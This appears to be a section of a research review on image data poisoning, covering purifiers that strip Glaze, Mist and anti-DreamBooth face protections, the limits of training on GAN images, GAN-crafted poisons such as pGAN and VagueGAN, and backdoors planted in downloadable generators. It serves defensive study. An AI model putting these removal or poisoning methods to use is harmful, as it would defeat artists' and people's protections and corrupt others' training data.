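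Pairs of clean and protected images help far more than clean images alone. ECLIPSE reached 82.80% against EM with 2,000 clean images, while BridgePure reached 93.81% with 2,000 pairs. The classifiers and training settings differ, but Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern within their own experiments, where 500 pairs weakened the protection more than adding 4,000 unprotected images to the training data did. A defender facing a secretive poisoner will rarely have such pairs, so these results are better evidence of how weak public protection tools are than of how well poisoned pools can be repaired.

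A leak from only part of the collection is also dangerous. When the attacker had pairs from just 10 of the 100 classes in LSP-protected CIFAR-100, five pairs per class were enough to raise accuracy on those 10 classes above the unprotected level. Accuracy probably rose that high because the other 90 classes stayed protected, so the classifier learned them badly and assigned fewer images to them by mistake.

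The same method removed protection from paintings. Glaze and Mist are public tools that alter an artwork so that an image generator trained on it cannot copy the artist's style. Wang and colleagues protected 20 paintings by one consenting artist, trained BridgePure on 5 or 10 further pairs, and fine-tuned the open image generator Stable Diffusion on the purified paintings. The generator's output no longer showed the patterns that the protection normally causes. The paper shows sample pictures but does not measure how closely the style matched. As a countermeasure, the researchers suggest that protection services check whether users own the images they submit.

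### Protecting faces from personalised generators

Removing protection from photographs of people may not require any pairs. DreamBooth fine-tunes a generator such as Stable Diffusion on a few pictures of a person so that it can produce new pictures of them in any setting. Several tools perturb photos to prevent this. In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four of these tools against purifiers that anyone can download. The simplest purifier consisted of two ordinary edge-preserving smoothing filters, which need no training. The others were DiffPure and GrIDPure, a version of DiffPure that works on overlapping tiles in many short rounds.

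The table shows how closely the generated faces resembled the real person, as scored by a face-recognition network. Lower scores mean better protection. Fine-tuning on unprotected photos gave a score of 0.69.

| Protection | Not purified | Smoothing filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
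| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The filters alone removed the protection that SimAC and DisDiff gave. HF-ADB concentrates its changes in fine detail so that they survive purification. They often did, but they gave little protection even before it. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the four methods keeps its effect. That is slightly too strong for Anti-DreamBooth with smoothing filters, where the similarity stayed at 0.55 and the faces were visibly worse. The diffusion purifiers, however, removed most of the protection that was left.

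The table covers one person and 30 generated images per cell. Tests of SimAC on a second person showed the same trend. The conditions favoured the protection, because the tools were set up for the generator and training prompt the attacker would use.

One response is to aim the perturbation at the purifier. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain why it is hard to make an ordinary protective perturbation survive. A diffusion purifier's output varies far more from run to run than a protected photo differs from the original. The protector cannot control the result precisely enough to deliver a particular pattern to the generator. Their method, AntiPure, instead tries to make the purifier itself damage the picture. It looks for a perturbation that maximises

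$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\bar{\alpha}_t - 1}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}}$$

The first term is the purifier's error in predicting the noise in an image. The second rewards fine detail in each small patch of the purifier's predicted image, and its weight grows as the noise level falls. The third rewards predictions that stay the same when the purifier is given the wrong noise level, which makes it harder for the purifier to adapt to the amount of noise. AntiPure mostly affects texture, because purification starts from an image that still has its large-scale structure.

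Yang and colleagues tested AntiPure on 50 people from each of two face datasets, using 40 iterations of GrIDPure followed by DreamBooth. In the main comparison, facial similarity was 0.611 on CelebA-HQ and 0.548 on VGGFace2, compared with 0.642 and 0.592 for the best of four earlier protections. Faces were still detectable in at least 90% of the generated images. The researchers concede that the method may not hide a person's identity, so they aim for visible flaws that let people recognise the picture as fake.

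The advantage depends on how long the attacker purifies. A separate test on CelebA-HQ compared AntiPure with Anti-DreamBooth, the strongest of the earlier methods. Unprotected photos gave a similarity of 0.694.

| GrIDPure iterations | Anti-DreamBooth | AntiPure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.602 | 0.636 |
| 20 | 0.635 | 0.627 |
| 30 | 0.647 | 0.608 |
| 40 | 0.639 | 0.599 |

More purification weakens Anti-DreamBooth but strengthens AntiPure, because with AntiPure each pass through the purifier adds damage. An attacker can limit that damage by stopping early. With the best number of iterations for each protection, the attacker reaches 0.647 against Anti-DreamBooth and 0.636 against AntiPure, a difference of only 0.011.

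AntiPure also needs full access to the purifier when it creates the perturbation, and attackers can switch to a different purifier after the photos are online. Smoothing filters would be an obvious choice against a pattern made of fine detail, but Yang and colleagues did not include them in the main comparison. They did save the CelebA-HQ photos as JPEGs, and they attribute the weaker results on that dataset partly to the compression.

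## What a classifier loses when it is trained on GAN images

A classifier trained on generated images may do badly on ordinary photographs, even when nobody has tampered with the original data, because generated images tend to be less varied than real ones. Most research on this problem is about whether generated images can replace real ones that are scarce or private, not about attacks.

### Training on a generated ImageNet

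In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class. They trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images and tested it on real photographs. They call the classifier's accuracy the generator's Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). If the generator had learned the real distribution, the classifier would be as accurate as one trained on the original photographs.

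They compared BigGAN-deep, then one of the best GANs, with two generators that are not GANs. VQ-VAE-2 pairs a codebook autoencoder with a network that composes new grids of codebook entries, and HAM predicts an image piece by piece. In the table, top-1 accuracy is how often the classifier's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is how often the right label is among its five best guesses. The last two columns give the usual measures of image quality, the Inception Score (IS, higher is better) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better).

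| Training images | Width in pixels | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 256 | 73.09 | 91.47 | 331.8 | 2.5 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 42.65 | 65.92 | 109.4 | 11.8 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 | 54.83 | 77.59 | 43.4 | 38.1 |
| Real | 128 | 68.82 | 88.79 | 165.4 | 1.6 |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 | 40.64 | 64.44 | 71.3 | 4.2 |
| HAM | 128 | 54.05 | 77.33 | 17.0 | 46.1 |

At the larger size, training on BigGAN-deep's images cost 30 points of top-1 accuracy, a relative fall of 41.6%. The relative fall in top-5 accuracy was 27.9%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two percentages.)

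The loss of accuracy varied widely by class. The classifier did worse than one trained on real photographs in nearly every class, but slightly better in six, including red fox, squirrel monkey and strawberry. Its accuracy was 0% for hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas, each tested on 50 photographs. A classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2 images had no class at 0% and was more accurate than the one trained on BigGAN-deep images in 87.6% of classes.

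Classifiers trained on GAN images can outperform those trained on images from other generative models. On CIFAR-10, classifiers reached 92.58% accuracy when trained on real images, 71.87% with images from BigGAN, 76.35% with images from an older conditional GAN, and 64.02% with images from PixelCNN, the type of model PixelDefend uses.

A high CAS would not prove that a generator is good. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator which had memorised its training set would score as well as the real data.

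### Why the usual quality scores missed the gap

Both quality scores rely on an Inception network, an existing classifier trained on ImageNet. The Inception Score is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}(p(y|x) \,\|\, p(y))\big)$$

where *p(y|x)* is the set of label probabilities that the network gives to image *x*, and *p(y)* is their average over all the generated images. The score is high if the network is confident about each image and the labels differ between images. It ignores variety within a class. A generator that always drew the same perfect picture for each of the 1,000 classes could reach the maximum score of 1,000.

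The FID compares the network's internal features for real and generated images:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here *μ* is the mean of the features and *Σ* is their covariance, with *r* for real images and *g* for generated ones. The covariance reflects variety only over the whole dataset. A generator can fail on every spatula image it produces without changing the FID much, because spatulas are only about a thousandth of the images.

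Ravuri and Vinyals tested the scores on BigGAN-deep by varying its truncation *τ*. The generator resamples any number in the latent code outside −2*τ* to 2*τ*, so a small *τ* gives typical, good-looking pictures with little variety.

| Truncation *τ* | IS | FID | Top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 339.1 | 20.8 | 5.11 |
| 0.6 | 299.5 | 12.4 | 25.51 |
| 1.0 | 214.6 | 7.4 | 39.07 |
| 1.5 | 109.4 | 11.8 | 42.65 |
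| 2.0 | 49.5 | 28.7 | 40.98 |

At a truncation level of *τ* = 0.2, the GAN images had a higher Inception Score than real photographs but were almost useless for training. Across the eight truncation levels in the paper, the correlation between Inception Score and top-1 accuracy was −0.86, so images with higher scores tended to produce less accurate classifiers.

The FID tracked accuracy better than the paper suggests. Ravuri and Vinyals report a correlation of 0.16 with accuracy, but their published figures give −0.16, which is at least the right sign for a distance. The FID improved along with accuracy up to *τ* = 1.0 and was misleading only beyond that. Choosing *τ* by FID would have lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, also found that FID and CAS were highly correlated when tuning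 the settings of a single diffusion model.

Comparing different kinds of generator by FID is much riskier. VQ-VAE-2's FID was more than three times as high as BigGAN-deep's, but a classifier trained on its images was 12 percentage points more accurate than one trained on BigGAN-deep's.

### Missing variety, missing objects and wrong labels

Mode collapse is the most likely reason for BigGAN-deep's poor result, although Ravuri and Vinyals did not trace the cause for each class. If all the generated balloons look alike, the classifier learns to recognise too narrow a range of balloons. A GAN's loss hardly penalises this lack of variety, whereas VQ-VAE-2 and HAM are trained to assign high probability to the training images, so their loss rises sharply if they give any of those images a very low probability.

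A generator can also leave objects out of a scene. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared 10,000 generated scenes with 10,000 real ones, using a segmentation network to assign each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. People, cars and fences took up fewer pixels in pictures of churches generated by Progressive GAN (2018) than in the photographs.

They summarised such differences with a distance calculated like the FID but based on the area each kind of object covers. For bedrooms, the distance between generated and real images was 22.6 for StyleGAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 428.4 for the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, the version Defense-GAN uses. The distance between two random samples of real bedrooms was 5.57.

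To find out how the objects went missing, Bau and colleagues tried to reproduce individual photographs. Searching for a latent code failed with a generator of 15 layers, so they searched for the input to its later layers instead. Those layers can produce every image the whole generator can, and more, so if they cannot reproduce a person, the whole generator cannot either. The search reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly, so a failed search was unlikely to be the reason an object was missing from a reproduced photograph.

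The rebuilt churches often looked clean and plausible, but the generator had left out large human figures rather than drawing them badly. A defender who checks generated images for blurry or distorted objects would therefore notice nothing wrong.

A GAN image may also no longer match its label. Given a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, a bedroom generator returned something like a bed with a white sheet. Keeping the label "dining table" would train the classifier on a mislabelled image. With newly sampled images, the label can be ambiguous. Azizi and colleagues warn that a text label may refer to several visual concepts, as with "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

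### How a minority shrinks

In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) measured how GANs affect the representation of groups that are already rare in the training data. They trained GANs on 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at American universities, and asked online workers to judge the gender features and skin colour of real and generated faces.

The workers saw mostly feminine features in 20% of the real faces but only 6.67% of those from DCGAN. Progressive GAN showed no comparable drop. The share of non-white faces fell from 24% to 1.33% with DCGAN and to 11.33% with Progressive GAN. The workers also agreed less often about DCGAN's minority faces, which suggests that DCGAN generated them less well.

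The samples were small, with 50 real faces and 150 from each generator. These counts reproduce the published significance levels for DCGAN, but for Progressive GAN they give a p-value of about 0.014 instead of the published 0.001. The evidence against Progressive GAN, the better generator, is therefore weaker than reported.

An invented example shows why a defender might miss such a shift. Suppose a pool of 50,000 images contains 5,000 trucks, 500 of which are fire engines. The defender replaces a random 30% of the pool with generated images. The 15,000 discarded images include about 150 fire engines, which leaves about 350. Fire engines make up 0.5% of the generated images, half their true rate, so the replacements add 75. The pool now has about 425 fire engines, 15% fewer than before.

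Suppose accuracy on fire engines falls from 90% to 80%. In a test set of 10,000 images that includes 1,000 trucks, 100 of them fire engines, the classifier makes ten more mistakes. Overall accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points and accuracy on trucks by one point, and either drop could be mistaken for random variation.

Deleting the 15,000 images without replacing them would leave fewer fire engines (350), but they would still make up 1% of the pool, compared with 0.85% after replacement. Whether the flagged images are deleted or replaced matters less than which images are flagged. A filter that looks for outliers might flag fire engines twice as often as other images. It would then remove 300 of them, and the pool would contain 275 after replacement.

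Generated images are unlikely to make up for the rare images a generator misses. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) describes an experiment on CIFAR-100 in which only 6.25% of the training images were real and corrupted copies stood in for synthetic data. The researchers made some classes much rarer than others and removed the 30 rarest from the corrupted copies to imitate a generator that misses them. The classifier learned the common classes early, from both real images and corrupted copies, but learned the rare ones only once the training set was large enough to include more real examples of them.

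### Rebuilding an image and drawing a new one

These losses are much smaller if the defender rebuilds existing images. Ravuri and Vinyals also trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs that VQ-VAE-2 had encoded and decoded. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, did the same with the autoencoders inside three text-to-image models, on 200 ImageNet classes. The table compares rebuilt images with images that each model generated from scratch. Classifiers trained on real images scored 73.1% in the first experiment and 73.0% in the second.

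| Model | Trained on rebuilt images (%) | Trained on drawn images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE-2 | 69.9 | 54.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5 | 45.5 |
| SDXL | 69.7 | 30.5 |
| Flux | 70.6 | 19.3 |

Rebuilding the images lowered accuracy by only two to four points. The originals had already determined which objects appear and how often, so the model could not leave out objects such as fire engines. Most of the loss was in fine detail. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues filtered the images to keep only fine detail, rebuilding lowered accuracy from 51.6% to about 37%. When they kept only the coarse structure, it fell from 64.5% to about 63%. Faint perturbations are also fine detail, so they may be hard for a purifier to remove without losing some useful detail.

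The quality scores were misleading here too. VQ-VAE-2's reconstructions looked almost identical to the original photographs, yet they had a worse FID than BigGAN-deep's images at *τ* = 1.0 (8.7 compared with 7.4). A classifier trained on the reconstructions reached 69.90% accuracy, compared with 39.07% for one trained on the GAN's images.

Rebuilding an image preserves its content only if the encoding keeps enough information about the original. These autoencoders encode the image in a large grid, whereas projection, as in Defense-GAN-Rec, uses only a short latent code. A high PSNR like the one claimed for PureVQ-GAN does not prove that the content survived, because an image with 1% of its pixels wrong by 25 levels and the rest exact still scores 40 decibels.

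A network can change a person's appearance even when it has the original photograph. Jain and colleagues trained CycleGAN, which translates pictures from one style to another, to make celebrities look like engineering professors. It added glasses, but also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and gave women more masculine features. The researchers showed examples but did not measure how often this happened. CycleGAN's task was to make faces resemble a skewed collection, so an autoencoder trained to copy its input should be less prone to the problem.

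### Newer generators and mixed training sets

Newer generators have surpassed BigGAN-deep's score. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model, on ImageNet. Its images gave a CAS of 64.96% at 256 pixels and 69.24% at 1,024 pixels, a few points below the 73.09% for real photographs in the 2019 test. Adding them to the real training set also improved several classifiers. Adding BigGAN-deep images to real data had raised top-5 accuracy by roughly 0.2%, and only at low truncation.

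However, Imagen had already been trained on a huge collection of outside images, so part of its advantage came from extra data. Without fine-tuning, newer models can be much worse. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested 13 open text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025, prompting them with only the class name. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on 100,000 images from each model. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on real photographs and on further images from the same model.

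| Model (year) | Real test images (%) | Generated test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The decline over time was uneven, but the newest model did worst. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer models produce a narrow range of attractive pictures, often with the object in the centre and a plain or blurred background. Detailed captions widened the range and improved accuracy. But the researchers used a language model to generate those captions from the real training images, which a defender may not trust.

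*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) studies a setting closer to that of a defender who trains a generator on the pool itself. Kua and Song trained four kinds of generator, none of them a GAN, on the same images as the classifier, and added the output to the real training set. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. Flipping, cropping and otherwise transforming the real images achieved most of the largest gains without a generator. Adding generated images is an easier test than replacing real ones, because the classifier keeps every real image. Kua and Song cite earlier work in which replacing many real images while keeping the training set the same size lowered accuracy.

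A smaller experiment in *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) found the same imbalance. Adding real images to a fixed set of synthetic ones clearly raised test accuracy, while adding synthetic images to a fixed set of real ones had no consistent effect.

GANs have improved since BigGAN. *CADMA* (2026) reports better coverage of the real images for StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN, although GANs averaged 0.527 for coverage on ImageNet, compared with 0.708 for diffusion models. A newer GAN would probably beat BigGAN-deep's 42.65%, but coverage scores don't show by how much. Training only on generated images was still worse than training on real ones, even with the fine-tuned Imagen, so the general finding from 2019 has held up.

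### Generators trained on generated images

A defender who keeps collecting data may repair the pool many times and train each new generator on the previously repaired pool. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), Alemohammad and colleagues showed in 2023 that such loops gradually lose quality or variety unless each round includes enough fresh real data. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that the rare parts of the original distribution disappear. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes two stages of this disappearance, in which errors first accumulate and the model drifts, and later the rare events disappear permanently.

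Image models can also start to copy their training images. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) trained a series of diffusion models, each only on images from the one before it. Early models produced new pictures, but later ones increasingly reproduced their training images, and both quality and diversity fell quickly.

The fire engines illustrate the difference that real data makes. Suppose every generator halves their share compared with its own training data:

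| Round | Whole pool replaced | 30% replaced, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 250 | 425 |
| 2 | 125 | 361 |
| 3 | 63 | 307 |
| 4 | 31 | 261 |

Replacing only part of the pool slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If the defender instead stores the original pool and starts every repair from it, the number stays at 425.

### What a defender should measure

The first requirement is a test on real images. Qwen-Image's classifier correctly labelled 97.9% of the model's own pictures but only 9.9% of real photographs, so a defender who tested and selected models only on generated images would have thought it excellent. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion after recreating 10,400 ImageNet photographs of bears and big cats with modern generators.

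Theory offers little protection here. Kua and Song use a standard inequality,

$$|R_P(f) - R_G(f)| \le d_{TV}(P, G)$$

where *R_P* and *R_G* are the error rates of a classifier *f* on real and generated images, and *d_TV* is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025), a network told real images from generated ones with over 98% accuracy. If the test used equal numbers of fresh images, the distance is at least 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96. The inequality then allows the two error rates to differ by 96 points or more.

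Accuracy should be broken down by class and, where possible, by subgroup. *Data Safety* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which classifiers trained on real and synthetic images had comparable overall accuracy but differed significantly in measures such as F1, which are more sensitive to uneven errors. The breakdown needs enough test images of each class. With 100 test images of fire engines and a true accuracy of 80%, chance can move the measured accuracy by about 8 points either way, so a ten-point drop would be hard to confirm.

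Label agreement is the share of generated images for which a classifier trained on trusted real images returns the intended label. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) reports both label agreement and the CAS for generated scans. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a generator that produces the same flawless frog image every time has perfect label agreement but is nearly useless for training. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Classifiers trained on real photographs did well on the newer models' images, but classifiers trained on those images did badly on photographs.

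Coverage, the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby in a feature space, detects the repeated frog. Density counts how many generated images fall close to real ones, so high density with low coverage means the generated images are concentrated in a few parts of that space. Like accuracy, coverage can hide the omission of a small group. If the generated images cover 80% of a pool but none of its 500 fire engines, covering all the fire engines as well would raise the figure only to 81%.

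## Poisons made by GANs, and generators that are themselves poisoned

The defences covered so far rely on tampered images differing from clean ones in faint pixel patterns, in a critic's score or in their distance from a generator's range. But an attacker can also train a GAN and use it to make poison that resembles clean data. The defender's generator may also be compromised, either because it was trained on poisoned data or because someone tampered with it before the defender downloaded it.

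### pGAN: poison trained to look genuine

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, built an attack called pGAN by adding a third network to the usual pair. The generator *G* makes poison for a class that the attacker has chosen, such as the digit 5. The discriminator *D* learns to tell this poison from genuine 5s. The classifier *C*, a stand-in for the victim's model, trains on a mixture of genuine images and poison. All three learn together:

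$$\min_G \max_{D,\,C} \; \alpha\, V(D, G) + (1-\alpha)\, W(C, G)$$

*V* is the usual GAN loss, restricted to the chosen class. *W* is the classifier's training loss with a minus sign:

$$W(C, G) = -\big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z[\ell(C, G(z))] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_x[\ell(C, x)]\big)$$

Here *ℓ* is the loss on one image and *λ* is the share of poison in the mixture. The classifier maximises *W*, which is ordinary training. The generator minimises *W*, and so learns to produce images that are hard for the classifier to fit to the label 5. Minimising *W* raises the loss on the poison, but the attacker wants errors on clean test images, and relies on the poison to shift the classifier's boundary enough to cause them.

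The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, trades damage against detectability. At *α* = 1 the classifier no longer affects the generator's training, and pGAN becomes an ordinary conditional GAN, whose output looks genuine and is not designed to do harm. At *α* = 0 nothing keeps the poison close to real data. Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrated this with two overlapping clouds of points. At *α* = 1 the poison covered the cloud whose label it carried. At 0.2 it moved towards the overlap but stayed close to genuine points, and at 0 it lay far from both the overlap and that cloud. When they added eight poisoned points to 40 genuine ones, only the conspicuous poison made with *α* = 0 did much damage to a simple linear classifier.

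If the share *λ* of poison is small, the classifier's loss hardly depends on the poison, so the generator gets little guidance from that loss and mostly learns to produce genuine-looking data. For this reason, pGAN was trained with a high share even when the plan was to inject much less.

### What pGAN did to digits and shoes

The main tests used two pairs of similar classes, the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST and the sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. The classifier trained on 500 images per class, and the attacker replaced genuine 5s or ankle boots with poison. With *α* = 0.1 and 40% of the training set poisoned, the error rate on digits rose from 2.5% to more than 12%. The error rate on shoes started higher, at 4.75%, but rose by less. All the poison went into one of two equal classes, so 80% of the images labelled 5 were poison. This is far more than the 1% used against PureVQ-GAN.

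A second experiment came closer to a practical attack. It used all ten digits and 10,000 training images, at most 4% of them poisoned, to make the classifier mistake 3s for 5s. If the 400 poisoned images replaced genuine 5s as before, though, they made up more than two fifths of that class. The share of 3s misread as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%. Since about a tenth of the test digits are 3s, this increase adds only about 1.2 points to the overall error rate, which a defender could easily overlook.

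The main tests used one outlier detector per class as the defence, each trained on 500 trusted images. The detector measured the distance from each training image to its five nearest neighbours among 20 trusted images, and removed the most distant images, with the threshold set to keep either 90% or 95% of genuine images. For every *α* of 0.1 or more, the detectors removed a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images.

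Such a filter slightly raises the share of poisoned images in the pool. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images are poisoned, and the filter removes 5% of the clean images and 2% of the poisoned ones. That leaves 196 poisoned images out of 956, so their share rises from 20% to 20.5%. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, the generator produces mostly typical images and few from the sparse edges of the genuine distribution. The lack of variety that makes GAN images poor training data therefore also helps them pass an outlier filter.

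This poison is hard to define as tampering because many of the fake ankle boots look like high-top sneakers or low-cut boots, as do some genuine boots in the dataset. A purifier would probably not help, because it removes faint patterns and keeps the content, while the harm here lies in the content and its label. If the purifier faithfully rebuilds a shoe halfway between the two classes, the result is still halfway between them and still labelled "ankle boot".

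The experiments favoured the attacker, who in the main tests knew the training data and the model and could choose the labels. More data weakened the attack. With 20% poison, the gap between the poisoned and clean classifiers shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. The detectors also used a crude test, comparing raw pixels. A better test might detect the poison, because its distribution differs from the genuine one whenever *α* is below 1, and Muñoz-González and colleagues note that pGAN's own discriminator always does better than chance. But that discriminator is trained on the poison, whereas a defender usually has no examples of it. De-Pois, whose critic has no examples of poison either, was least accurate against GAN-crafted samples.

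### VagueGAN: deliberately poor images in federated learning

In federated learning the server cannot see the training images, so the poison only has to produce a model that looks normal. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called VagueGAN that exploits this. Each malicious client trains a conditional GAN on its own data, stops while the generated images are still blurred and noisy, and replaces all its training images with them, leaving the labels unchanged.

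The attacker adjusts the quality of the images in two ways. One is the length of training. More training makes the poison harder to detect but less harmful, and on Fashion-MNIST the images stopped being vague after about 600 passes through the data. The other is a "suppression factor" *κ* in the loss:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log((1+\kappa)D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-(1+\kappa)D(G(z)))]$$

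In the experiments, raising *κ* from 0.1 to 0.4 made the attack more damaging and easier to detect. Sun and colleagues' explanation for this is doubtful. They derive that at the optimum the generated density is (1 − *κ*)/(1 + *κ*) times the real one everywhere. With *κ* = 0.2 that ratio is two thirds, which is impossible because both densities must integrate to 1. Substituting *D′* = (1 + *κ*)*D* turns the formula into the original GAN loss, so in theory *κ* should not change the generator's target. Its effect presumably comes from disturbing training that stops early.

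The table shows the shared model's accuracy in per cent when 30% of the 60 clients were malicious and all clients had similar data. Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | No attack | Label flips | Heavy random noise | VagueGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.73 | 98.11 | 98.11 | 97.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.97 | 85.48 | 85.56 | 84.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.28 | 72.85 | 73.11 | 71.93 |
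| CIFAR-100 | 55.71 | 46.68 | 48.58 | 39.38 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 49.25 | 42.01 | 36.17 | 29.35 |

VagueGAN did the most damage in every row, but only by about one point or less on the three easier datasets. The comparison with label flips is uneven, because the flips changed only some classes while VagueGAN replaced all of a client's data. The results also lack a useful control in which clients replace their data with the output of an ordinary GAN. Such images can make poor training data even without malicious intent, so part of the damage may come from the replacement itself.

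### Using the sameness of GAN output against the attacker

Common detectors compress each client's model to two numbers and look for clients far from the rest. They work well against label flips but barely work against VagueGAN, whose models end up among the honest ones. Sun and colleagues noticed a different sign of the attack, which is that a VagueGAN client's models varied less from round to round than an honest client's. They attribute this to GAN-generated images being similar to one another, so that they push the model to much the same place each time.

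The MCD defence collects each client's compressed models over 80 rounds and treats each model as a point. It computes the centre of the client's points and their average distance from it, called the "footprint". MCD treats a client as suspicious if its centre or footprint differs too much from a baseline. In one published run on Fashion-MNIST, the four VagueGAN clients had footprints between 0.92 and 1.35, while the 16 honest clients had footprints between 3.29 and 8.33.

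The next table shows how many of the four malicious clients each method detected on average, and the final accuracy under VagueGAN. Without an attack, accuracy was 87.97%. PCA and UMAP are standard ways of compressing the models.

| Detector | Label flips caught | Heavy noise caught | VagueGAN caught | Accuracy under VagueGAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 86.01 |
| UMAP | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 85.96 |
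| MCD | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 87.86 |

These results do not include false alarms. MCD flags clients whose suspicion score exceeds the median by a set factor between 1 and 3, but Sun and colleagues do not say which factor they used. In the published run, any factor below about 2.2 would have flagged at least one honest client. The baseline needs a client known to be honest, such as the server training on its own data, so this defence depends on trusted data too.

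MCD works only if the attacker keeps using the same GAN. Sun and colleagues concede that an attacker who varies the settings could avoid the consistency that MCD looks for. Retraining the GAN every few rounds might be enough to do this, though it would take more computation.

### A backdoor in a downloaded generator

A defender who lacks the data or hardware to train a generator may download one. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, showed how someone could tamper with it first. Their backdoored generator *G\** behaves normally for ordinary latent codes, but one secret code, the trigger, produces a picture of the attacker's choice. The attacker starts from a clean generator *G* and minimises

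$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\lVert G^*(z) - G(z) \rVert_2^2\big] + \lambda\, \lVert G^*(z_{\text{trigger}}) - x_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2$$

The first term keeps ordinary output unchanged, and the second trains the generator to output the picture *x_target*. The attacker can use one of three methods. In ReD, the attacker retrains the existing weights. In ReX, the attacker keeps those weights fixed and trains additional units alongside them. In TrAIL, the attacker trains a backdoored generator from scratch.

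ReX worked even on StyleGAN, a large generator of realistic faces. Planting a picture of a stop sign took less than a day on one graphics card, while training StyleGAN from scratch takes more than 41 days on the same type of card. The pixels of ordinary faces changed by just over 2% on average.

Looking at samples is a weak check for a backdoor. If the generator is continuous, latent codes very close to the trigger must also produce odd pictures, so random sampling could in principle reveal the backdoor, but the chance can be negligible. In one example from the paper, the planted picture appears only when all 128 numbers of a latent code are positive, which happens about three times in 10³⁹ draws.

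A directed search is more effective. The defender picks a picture that the generator should not be able to produce and uses gradient descent to look for a latent code that produces it. The table compares both checks on a small CIFAR-10 generator whose planted picture was an icon of a devil's face. The last two columns give the squared distance between the icon and the closest output found, so a value near zero means the check exposed the backdoor.

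| Generator | FID | Best of 1 million samples | Directed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.4 | 1,078 | 263 |
| TrAIL | 53.6 | 857 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 51.5 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 51.6 | 1,078 | 363 |

The search exposed TrAIL and ReD but not ReX, probably because of vanishing gradients. It also requires a good guess about what the attacker planted. For the small generators, a look at the weights revealed ReX, because the added units leave large blocks of zeros. With StyleGAN the weights looked normal, so the search seemed to be the only way to find the backdoor. Rawat and colleagues therefore recommend combining several inspections:

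- Check the network's structure for parallel paths, unusual weights and excessive size.
- Run it and look for neurons that stay inactive on all ordinary inputs.
- Draw many samples and examine the strangest ones.
- Search for suspicious outputs by gradient descent.

They also suggest continuing to train the generator on its own ordinary output, in the hope that it forgets the trigger.

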